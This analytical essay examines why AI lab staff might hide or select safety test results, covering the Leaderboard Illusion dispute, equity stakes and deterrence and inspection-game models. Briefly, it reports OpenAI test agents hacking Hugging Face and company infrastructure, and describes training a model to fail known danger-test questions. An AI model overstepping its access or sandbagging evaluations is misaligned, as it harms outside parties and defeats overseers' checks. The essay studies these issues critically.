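About three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of live comparisons from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models competing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

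A company that tests 27 variants privately and publishes one score can select its result as the tester did from her five runs, but in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the gain. In one place they say that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures can't both follow from the same assumptions. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above, so the first figure implies a standard deviation between variants of about 65 points and the second implies about 27.

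LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the researchers picked the simulation's spread arbitrarily and that the result does not show anything about the real leaderboard. LMArena estimates that the gain is around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new users vote. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena operates the leaderboard and several of the critics disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on it.

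Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the gap is statistical noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it submits several entries and publishes the best. Two different candidate versions of a larger Cohere model scored further apart, at 1059 and 1097.

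Much of the dispute comes from confusing luck with real differences between variants. LMArena says that if a company picks a variant that scored well by luck, fresh votes will bring its rating back down. A variant that really is better at pleasing voters will keep its high rating, and LMArena thinks it is good that the leaderboard helps companies find such models. But this defence works only if the company releases the variant it tested. With Llama 4, Meta released a different one, so users could not have learned how good the public version was from more votes on the experimental version.

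Private testing can also give a company data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer could instead use training to lower the score, by teaching a model to refuse or fail the known questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data.

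LMArena also disputed the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that Cohere had itself tested nine models since January 2025. It did announce that it would mark retired models and state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would also label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. These plans did not meet the researchers' main request, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. The researchers later softened the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and the version presented at the NeurIPS conference says that "one provider" tested the 27 variants.

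The paper shows that large developers had the opportunity to select scores on a test they cared about, and in the Llama 4 episode, one of them published a score from a model it did not release. The paper does not show that any company cherry-picks the results of danger tests. Outsiders could count the private variants only because the leaderboard was public and its users could see the aliased models. They cannot count a company's attempts at a danger test it runs on its own computers.

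### Who sets the scope and the framing

A report can also mislead because its investigators were not allowed to examine everything relevant. People argued publicly about this in August 2026, after OpenAI let outsiders study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company by two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined, according to Greenblatt. Wijk and colleagues stated at the start that earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's investigation process were out of scope.

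Readers on the forum LessWrong who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* welcomed the investigation but objected to its terms. One complained that the investigators could answer only seven set questions, which left out whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and that they had no access to the model behind 95 per cent of the activity. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same investigators back after the next incident.

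Others defended the arrangement. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The company said that its own researchers could not use the missing model either. There was also a huge amount of material, and one commenter noted that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. Some gaps are unavoidable under those conditions, and one of the investigators said in the same discussion that they never had time to study how the agents' runs ended. They also said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

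Lack of time explains why the investigators didn't finish everything within their scope, but it explains less well why OpenAI limited the scope to certain dates. Unlike a limit set before anyone knows the results, this one could have been meant to hide results, because OpenAI chose the dates after the attack, when it already knew something about what they excluded. But it had described the excluded incidents in a public conference talk, so it wasn't concealing that they had happened. The narrow scope only prevented outsiders from checking its account of them.

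OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that outsiders published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), giving readers a rare chance to compare how two groups framed one event. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objected that the company's report treated the problem as mostly prosaic and quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, which the outside report did quote. An account of what the agents did can be accurate without that reasoning, but readers will find it harder to judge whether the incident was a security failure or a case of models knowingly breaking rules.

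A company's control over what the public sees doesn't always mislead. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025 and concluded that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Llama 4 is an unusually well documented case of selective reporting, but the intentions of the people involved are still disputed. Someone at Meta may have expected readers to miss the word "Experimental", or may have thought it was enough of a warning. LeCun's word "fudged" suggests the first, but he didn't say who made which decisions.

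A pattern of choices is better evidence of intent than a single choice, but by less than it seems. Suppose an auditor finds ten judgement calls in a danger test, and nine or more of them lowered the score. If each call were an independent coin toss, that would happen about 1 per cent of the time. But the calls are not independent, because they share causes. A team with too little time will use fewer tools, make fewer attempts and skip the difficult set-ups, all of which tend to lower a danger score whether or not anyone wants it lower. Testers can also talk themselves into the convenient choice and sincerely believe it was right.

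The order of events is often more revealing. A scoring rule written before the first run can't be a reaction to the result, which is one argument for registering test plans in advance. It is much more incriminating if someone asks, an hour after a bad score, whether there is "another way to count these". A rule adopted after the result may still be the better one, since people often notice that a rule is flawed only when it produces a strange result.

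A reviewer doesn't always need to determine the tester's intent. If a tester changed the scoring rule after seeing a score of 52, and the raw answers still exist, the reviewer can apply the original rule to them and show the board both scores.

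## What an employee stands to gain or lose

A tester gains from reporting the lowest of five scores only if a low score benefits her, which depends on her pay, her shares and who decides on her next promotion. The table lists the main personal stakes and compares what she could lose from a bad result with what she could lose if the company found out she had hidden it.

| Stake | Possible cost of a bad safety result | Possible cost if she hides it and the company finds out |
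|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | Any bonus that depends on the launch | Both, if the company dismisses her |
| Promotion | Credit for a launch that slips | Her prospects at the company |
| Vested shares | Part of their value, if the price falls | Part of their value, if the scandal hurts the company |
| Unvested shares | Part of their value | All of them, if the company dismisses her |
| Chances to sell shares | A lower price or a postponed sale | Little, if she sold before the truth came out |
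| Standing among colleagues | The goodwill of people who worked on the launch | Their trust |
| Future employment | A warm reference from her manager | Her reputation across a small industry |
| Visa status | Nothing, while she keeps her job | Her right to stay in the country |
| Belief in the mission | Some of her faith in the company | Her sense of having done right |

Some of these stakes vary a lot between people in the same job. A US work visa such as the H-1B depends on the employer, and a dismissed worker normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A tester on such a visa can therefore have much more to lose than an equally paid colleague who doesn't need one. Belief in the mission varies too. One person who joined to make AI safe may be unable to bury a finding, while another may be willing to because they think a delay would help a more careless rival.

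### What staff own

Shares are now by far the largest financial stake for employees at Anthropic. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees' options and restricted stock units were worth about $232 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). (An option is a right to buy a share at a price set when the company granted it, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met.) The company has about 5,300 employees, so the average holding is nearly $44 million, excluding the seven founders, who hold $19 billion to $20 billion each.

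Few people hold the average amount. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reported that options granted through 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents. Someone who took a junior job early may therefore own more than an executive hired this year. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower valuation, which partly explains the difference. Both estimates come from models because the prospectus does not list individual payouts.

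At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of this had vested, but holders could still lose the other $46 billion if they left.

Salaries are small compared with equity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, of which only $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). About three quarters of the total was stock units and options. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, got 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the following three years, so each further month in the job gives him about 292,000 more, worth about $24 million at the listing price.

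OpenAI's staff equity is harder to assess. The company has filed confidentially for a listing and doesn't plan to go public before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are already listed, but their accounts cover huge workforces that mostly do not build AI models. Their share prices also depend heavily on advertising. If a delayed model cut the value of such a company's AI business by 2 per cent, and that business made up a fifth of the company's value, the shares would fall by 0.4 per cent. A researcher there would therefore lose less from the delay than one with an equal holding in a company that sells only AI.

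### Equity works in two directions

An employee with $5 million in shares who expects a delay to cut their value by 2 per cent stands to lose $100,000. If she can prevent the delay by leaving out a finding, she has a financial reason to do so.

But suppose $2 million of her shares have not vested and she would forfeit them if the company dismissed her. Hiding the finding would then risk twenty times as much money as it would save. How strongly that deters her depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone checks, finds out what she did and acts on it.

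This deterrent works only if the company wants to know the truth. If executives want the finding hidden, they can dismiss an employee who refuses to hide it, and she loses the $2 million for being honest. Some executives are partly protected against such a loss. Rao's contract gives him a year's salary and some extra vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause or he leaves for good reason, according to Financial Express. An employee with a clause like that risks less money by refusing an order.

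Shares an employee already owns can also discourage her from concealing a danger if she expects to keep them for years. The danger may later cause an accident or a lawsuit that lowers the share price. If she plans to sell next week, she bears almost none of that loss.

So it matters when staff can sell. Before the listing, they depended largely on sales Anthropic arranged. In a 2025 buyback, staff with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported. The listing price seven months later was more than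 three times as high, so those who had kept their shares did much better.

Since the listing, eligible staff have been able to sell 10 per cent of their holdings, and they can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. Anyone planning to sell then has a reason to hope that any bad news comes after the sale. At other times, most employees must use what US securities law calls a 10b5-1 plan. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that such a plan fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and that Anthropic will make many employees wait 60 days.

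Plans that schedule share sales in advance make it hard for an employee to trade on a secret test result, but they don't remove her incentive to keep it secret. If her plan sells shares on 1 March, she is better off if a bad result comes out on 2 March than if it comes out before the sale. Spreading the sales over many dates would weaken that incentive, because she would sell only a small part of her shares on any one date.

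Being able to sell shares may also make some employees more willing to risk their jobs. An employee who has sold $4 million of shares can live without her job, and another $100,000 may mean little to her. There is some evidence the other way in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, where Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few staff had left Anthropic and that they understood what they could give up by leaving. That is one businessman's impression from the days of the listing, before most staff had been able to sell much.

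### Who can move the share price

Most employees own shares whose price they can't affect. A tester's result must pass through a report, a review and an executive's decision before it delays anything. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her result alone will cause the delay, the $100,000 in the example shrinks to an expected $5,000.

The chief executive can order the delay himself. A 2 per cent fall in the share price would take about $390 million off a founder's stake of about $19.5 billion. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Each sold only about 1.4 per cent of their holdings, so the sales barely reduced their exposure.

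The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) noted. This reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but founders who want to fund good causes still want it to be high. Staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can also pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much. For those who pledge, a fall in the price means less money for causes they care about.

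Even insiders can only guess at the size of the price effect. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were trading at $82.78 on their fourth day, so a holding worth $5 million at the opening had fallen to about $3.7 million. The Straits Times linked the fall to a broad sell-off in technology shares and to worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. A 2 per cent loss from one delayed launch would be hard to detect amid swings like that, though it would still leave shareholders worse off on average.

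On that fourth day, Axios reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Anthropic's shares fell below the listing price for the first time that day, but they had been falling since the debut, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings had any effect. Investors had also already read about the problem in Anthropic's prospectus, where the first risk factor concerns models that act in unintended or misaligned ways. A missed launch might surprise them more than another such finding. But a delay could support the price if investors thought it had prevented an expensive accident.

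Members of oversight bodies have different stakes. Neil Shah, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee. Starting with the 2027 annual meeting, the company's outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so about three quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They also have the most to lose if the share price falls.

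A tester who can't move the share price may still feel pressure from colleagues who think she can. If they expect a delay to lower the price by 2 per cent, a colleague with the average Anthropic holding would expect to lose about $880,000 on paper. That can affect how she feels about the next meeting even if no one threatens her.

### When one task is easier to measure

Rewards can damage safety work even when no one hides anything, because they can change where people put their effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks. Her employer sees only an imperfect measure of each task, and pays her a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to each measure.

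Suppose she spends *t₁* hours on getting a model launched quickly and *t₂* hours on testing it carefully. If the measures are right on average, her expected pay is

*a* + *b₁t₁* + *b₂t₂*

where *a* is the fixed sum and *b₁* and *b₂* are the rates. Work also has a cost to her in tiredness and lost free time. The two tasks are perfect substitutes if this cost, *C*(*t₁* + *t₂*), depends only on her total hours and not on how she divides them.

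An extra hour on the launch earns her *b₁* and costs her *C′*, the cost of one more hour at her current total. An extra hour of testing earns *b₂* and costs exactly the same. She keeps adding hours to a task until the reward equals the cost, so she will do some of both only if

*b₁* = *C′*(*t₁* + *t₂*) = *b₂*

An employee will split her time between a launch and testing only if both pay her the same hourly rate. If the launch pays $100 an hour and testing pays $40, she gains $60 for every hour she moves from testing to the launch, so she stops testing altogether, even though the company is paying her to test.

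The company could raise the testing rate to $100, but careful testing is hard to measure. A count of completed tests says little about how hard she tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether she finds a danger depends partly on whether there was one to find. Her pay would then depend heavily on luck. Holmström and Milgrom assume that employees dislike this, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. With independent measurement errors, the extra cost is

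½*r*(*b₁²σ₁²* + *b₂²σ₂²*)

where *r* is her dislike of risk and each *σ²* is the variance of the error in measuring that task.

A company that wants both tasks from one person therefore has to choose a single rate, *b*, for the two of them. Let *B* be the value of an hour of her work, divided between the tasks as the company wishes, and let *k* be the amount by which the cost of another hour rises with each hour she works. Raising *b* by a dollar gets 1/*k* more hours out of her, each worth *B* − *b* after her own cost, but adds *rb*(*σ₁²* + *σ₂²*) to the cost of risk. The best rate is where the two balance:

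*b* = *B* / (1 + *rk*(*σ₁²* + *σ₂²*))

As testing gets harder to measure, *σ₂²* grows and the best rate for both the launch and testing falls towards zero, so the company ends up paying a flat salary. The employee may still work, because the model assumes that people will do some work without extra reward. A flat salary also gives her no financial reason to favour either task.

This is the argument for weaker launch bonuses, and the other remedy is to give launch work and testing to different people. Suppose an hour of work is worth $100, *rkσ₁²* is 1 for launch work and *rkσ₂²* is 8 for testing. One person doing both should get $10 an hour on top of her fixed pay. If the jobs are separate, the company can offer the launch engineer $50 an hour and the tester about $11, and the engineer's bonus no longer draws anyone away from testing.

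Real employees are less extreme than the one in the model. Many get tired of doing one thing all day, and many testers care about the work. If launch work pays $100 an hour and testing pays $40, a tester who privately values an hour of careful testing at $60 no longer prefers the launch. But a launch bonus of $110 an hour would make her prefer it again.

The remedies also have to cover more than the formal bonus. If managers promote the people who ship products, promotion also rewards launching, and cutting the bonus doesn't change that. Shares can too, because investors see launch dates much more easily than the quality of a test. Even a separate testing team has some reason to want the launch on time if its members own a lot of shares. When the testing and product teams disagree, the person above them who has to decide usually owns even more.

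### Kokotajlo and Coxon

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity if he didn't sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article arguing for stronger legal protection.

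Kokotajlo had already earned the shares at risk. Vesting is supposed to settle who owns them, so an estimate based only on his employment dates would have put his potential loss at zero. His case also helps explain why Kahn's sources, speaking that same year, feared losing shares they had earned. The agreement would have restricted criticism of any kind, so it mattered even if he knew of no hidden test result. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

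Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up unvested shares, the first of which were due two months later (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, which could have given him a reason to criticise Anthropic. But in his resignation post he said that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and it is hard to see why his OpenAI shares would lead him to criticise both.

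Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners or skip steps in oversight, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He gave up his shares because of what he expected to happen, so his resignation is not evidence that Anthropic suppressed a finding.

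Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee felt able to say this without resigning first. A new tester might not, because her dismissal would attract less attention and she would probably find it harder to get another job.

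If Coxon had waited two more months, he would have kept some of the shares. An employee with the same worries but a little less certainty has a reason to wait for the vesting date before saying anything. After that date, more shares typically vest every month or quarter, which gives the employee a reason to keep waiting.

### The Movchan survey

Kokotajlo and Coxon are known because they put their money at risk. People who kept quiet and kept their shares are much harder to count, though an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency seems to provide a figure. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting.

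The survey's sample and method are not available, so these figures can't be applied to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. "AI workers" could mean researchers who test frontier models or people who add chatbots to shopping sites. If people chose whether to take part, those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

The headline is also broader than the survey question supports. Respondents said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82 per cent would therefore include someone who once didn't challenge a colleague's inflated accuracy figure, as well as someone who said nothing in a meeting but emailed the head of safety an hour later.

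The answers about motives are slightly more useful, because they suggest that some people in the industry consider their shares when deciding whether to speak up. The two-point gap between fear of a blacklist and fear for equity can't be interpreted without a sample size. A better survey would ask staff at named developers whether they had ever withheld a specific safety finding, who was entitled to it, and whether they told anyone later.

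## What models of deterrence and inspection predict

An employee who would lose $2 million in unvested shares for hiding a safety finding may hide it anyway if she doubts that anyone will find out. Economists' standard model for working out how much doubt is enough comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

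Applied to safety work, Becker's rule is that a person conceals a finding when

*G* > *pL* + *m*

where *G* is what she gains by hiding it, *p* is the detection probability, *L* is what she loses if the company catches her, and *m* is the moral cost, meaning the sum she would pay to keep a clear conscience. The product *pL* is the expected sanction.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a tester would gain $300,000 by hiding a bad result, would lose $2 million if caught, and would feel no guilt, so *m* is zero. She breaks even when *p*, the chance of being caught, is 15 per cent, because 15 per cent of $2 million is $300,000. If she thinks the chance is lower, she conceals the result.

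Suppose her report has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, a check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing her, and the company has a 50 per cent chance of acting if she is exposed. The probability that she is sanctioned, *p*, is then only 5 per cent. The expected sanction is $100,000, a third of what she gains, so it does not deter her.

| What the company does | Chance of a check | Chance the check finds it | Chance the company acts | *p* | Expected sanction |
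|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% | $100,000 |
| Checks four times as many reports | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | $400,000 |
| Makes its checks thorough | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% | $200,000 |
| Makes its checks thorough and always acts | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | $400,000 |

Checking 80 per cent of reports deters the employee in this example. Checking the original 20 per cent also deters her if the checks never miss anything and the company never lets an offender off. No real check is that good, but a company that wants more deterrence may not need more checks. It may get more by giving the existing checkers the raw logs, or by deciding in advance what happens to someone who falsifies a report.

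Delayed detection weakens deterrence. If the company takes three years to catch her and she discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year, an expected sanction of $400,000 is worth about $300,500 to her today. That is barely enough to deter her, and at a discount rate of 11 per cent she would conceal.

Delay reduces the expected sanction much more when shares vest over time than it does through discounting alone. If the whole $2 million is in shares that vest evenly over four years, only $500,000 is still unvested after three. Unless the company has granted her more shares or can reclaim the vested ones, the expected sanction falls to $100,000 before discounting and about $75,000 after it. An error that emerges only after a model has been in use for years may therefore cost the person responsible very little.

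So far the tester has treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million as exactly equivalent to losing $100,000 for certain. Most people with a lot to lose probably don't. Suppose she has $2.5 million in all, including the shares, and values money by its logarithm, so that halving her wealth always hurts equally. She then breaks even when

ln(2.5) = (1 − *p*) ln(2.8) + *p* ln(0.8)

The left side is her position if she is honest. The right side combines the $2.8 million she has if she gets away with it and the $0.8 million she has if she doesn't. The solution is a *p* of about 9 per cent, so deterring a cautious person takes much less checking than the simple calculation suggests, while deterring someone who enjoys a gamble takes more.

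Deterrence depends on an insider's own estimate of *p*, the probability of being caught. A company that secretly checks every report will catch people, but it won't deter anyone who believes that nobody checks.

### Why the penalty has a ceiling

Checks cost money, but a threat costs little if nobody has to carry it out. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the expected sanction, society can cut the chance of conviction, raise the punishment by the same proportion, and deter just as many people with fewer police and judges. The cheapest policy would then be a very small chance of a very severe punishment. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals so harshly while convicting few of them.

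An AI developer can follow that policy only to a limited extent. In the example, replacing a 20 per cent chance of losing $2 million with a 2 per cent chance of losing $20 million would let the company do a tenth of the checking, but the tester doesn't have $20 million. Her employer can fire her, cancel her unvested shares, damage her reputation and perhaps sue her for some of her savings. Courts can impose heavier penalties, but only if the conduct is illegal and someone proves it.

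Once the penalty has reached its ceiling, the company has to raise *p* or reduce *G*. If the tester stood to gain $2.5 million, she would come out ahead even if the company was certain to catch her. More checking can't deter her through money alone, so the company has to ensure that nobody in her position gains so much from a good result. The problem gets worse with seniority, because a founder whose stake rises or falls by hundreds of millions of dollars depending on a launch date can't lose a comparable sum by being dismissed from a salaried job.

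Imposing the maximum penalty for every offense may also encourage further concealment. A tester who has hidden one result and expects to lose her job if caught has little to lose by hiding another. In *Fraud Power Laws*, a model of how corporate frauds grow, leaving frauds below a certain size undetected can prevent large ones if punishment rises steeply enough with size. The analogy is imperfect because fraud can be measured in dollars, while a small omission from a safety report may conceal a large danger. Still, the model supports treating someone who corrects her own report differently from someone who waits to be caught.

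### When the company also chooses

The calculation so far treats the rate of checking as fixed. In practice, a manager decides whether each check is worth the money, and her decision depends on how honest she thinks the staff are. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose that an inspection costs the company *c*, always exposes a violation, and averts harm *h* when there is one. If the company inspected every report, nobody would conceal anything, and the inspections would be wasted. If it stopped inspecting, everyone would conceal, and inspecting would be worthwhile again. Neither policy can last, so the only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides are unpredictable and neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

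To find it, let *q* be the share of reports that the company inspects and *v* the share that contain violations. The tester is indifferent between honesty and concealment when her gain equals her expected loss, *G* = *qL*. The company is indifferent about inspecting when the cost equals the harm it expects to avert, *c* = *vh*. So

*q* = *G*/*L* and *v* = *c*/*h*

With the same $300,000 and $2 million as before, the company inspects 15 per cent of reports. If an inspection costs $50,000 and averts $1 million of harm when it finds a violation, 5 per cent of reports contain one.

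In these formulas, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so the violation rate doesn't depend on the penalty, *L*. If the company doubles the penalty to $4 million, it can keep staff indifferent with half as many inspections, so it inspects 7.5 per cent of reports and violations stay at 5 per cent. It saves $3,750 a report on inspections, but it misses more violations, which adds $3,750 a report in harm.

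The violation rate does change with the share of the harm that falls on the company. If a hidden danger would do $1 million of damage but the company would bear only $250,000 of it, inspecting is worthwhile only when violations are four times as common, so the rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Staff conceal more in this case because the company has less reason to inspect, not because they are less honest.

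| Case | Reports inspected | Reports with a violation | Average harm per report, to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% | 5% | $42,500 |
| Penalty doubled to $4 million | 7.5% | 5% | $46,250 |
| Company bears a quarter of the harm | 15% | 20% | $170,000 |
| Inspections expose half of violations, and the company acts on half of those | 60% | 10% | $70,000 |
| Binding inspection rate of 16% | 16% | 0% | $0 |

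The fourth row shows the results for the imperfect checks from the earlier example, on the assumption that an inspection averts the harm whenever it exposes the violation. The company needs four times as many inspections to keep staff indifferent between complying and violating. It is also less willing to pay for them, because each one averts less harm on average.

A more natural way to read a violation rate of 5 per cent is that staff differ in their gains and scruples and the most tempted twentieth conceal, rather than that each person chooses at random. Managers also don't know the violation rate. They have to estimate it from the results of past inspections, so a company that inspects little will have little evidence.

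### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The last row of the table assumes that the company announces a binding commitment to inspect 16 per cent of reports, whatever it expects to find. The expected sanction is then $320,000, more than the tester's gain, so she reports honestly. The inspections cost the company an average of $8,000 a report, compared with $50,000 a report for inspections and harm together without the commitment.

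The size of the penalty matters again when the company commits to an inspection rate. If the penalty *L* were $4 million, the company could announce a rate of 8 per cent and get the same honesty at half the cost. Harm to outsiders matters less, because committing saves the company money even if it bears only a quarter of the damage.

Because the inspections will never find anything, someone in the finance department will point out after a year of clean results that the company could skip them and save $8,000 a report. That will be true as long as the staff don't find out. Once they do, the company is back in the inspection game. So the inspection rate has to bind people who have a good reason to break it, which may mean writing it into a contract or giving the budget to someone who can't spend it on anything else.

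Staff should know that the company will inspect about one report in six, but not which ones. With a fixed quota, staff can sometimes predict which reports will escape inspection. If the company promises 16 inspections for every 100 reports and has done all 16 by October, staff know that it won't inspect any more until January. Drawing lots separately for each report avoids this problem, because every report has the same chance of inspection.

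### Reviewers who keep quiet

The inspection game assumes that the inspector wants to find violations and reports what she finds. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, dropped that assumption. He modelled a three-layer organisation in which a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal. He argued that coalitions between members of an organisation can considerably reduce supervisory effort and the information that travels up the hierarchy.

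Suppose a reviewer discovers the tester's hidden result. The tester would lose $2 million if the reviewer reported it, so she would give up almost that much to keep the reviewer quiet. In models like Tirole's, the tester pays a bribe. Inside an AI company, she is more likely to offer a career favour, such as a place on the next big project or a good word from her manager, who also wanted the launch on time. If the favour is worth $60,000 to the reviewer and the company gives the reviewer nothing for reporting, the reviewer does better by staying quiet.

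The company can change that by paying the reviewer more than $60,000 for each confirmed finding, although a large reward might tempt her to report violations that didn't happen. It can also check her work. If she would lose $1 million when caught covering up, she breaks even at a 6 per cent chance of exposure, by the same inequality that applied to the tester.

If the company does neither, more inspections may not help. In the earlier figures, a check has a 50 per cent chance of finding the violation, and the company acts on half of the cases it hears about. If reviewers also keep quiet about half of what they find, then even checking every report gives a detection probability of only 12.5 per cent, below the 15 per cent needed to deter the tester.

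Harsher penalties can make collusion worse, because a tester who would lose $4 million will offer up to twice as much for silence as one who would lose $2 million. A reviewer who wants no favours may also hesitate to destroy a colleague's career over one bad decision. Either response lowers *p* as *L* rises.

A reviewer and a tester can also collude before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to distinguish an agreement to misrepresent what supervision found from a payment to the supervisor for not monitoring at all. In safety work, the second kind might be an understanding that the reviewer won't ask for the raw logs. It is harder to prove, since the reviewer can truthfully say that she saw nothing wrong. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when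 supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That is one reason to automate logging, so that a reviewer can check the logs in minutes and would find it hard to explain why she hadn't.

These models don't capture well how career favours differ from bribes. Nobody has to propose a deal. A reviewer may keep quiet because she expects to need a manager's support next year, and the manager may never learn that she did him a favour. But she can't hold him to a bargain neither of them mentioned, so she may gain much less from keeping quiet than she would under a contract.

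### When the top prefers the false report

All of these models assume a principal who wants the truth, but the executives of an AI company may not want it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, pointed out that managers who own only a small part of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even when the company loses more than it gains.

In the inspection game, an executive in that position weighs the cost of an inspection against the harm she would bear herself. If she expects to bear less than the $50,000 an inspection costs, she orders none, and every tester who gains from concealment conceals. The formula *c*/*h* no longer applies, since it would give a violation rate above 100 per cent.

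The tester's own calculation also changes, because honesty now carries a risk. Let *r* be the chance that leaders punish her for reporting the bad result, and *H* what she loses if they do. She conceals when

*G* + *rH* > *pL* + *m*

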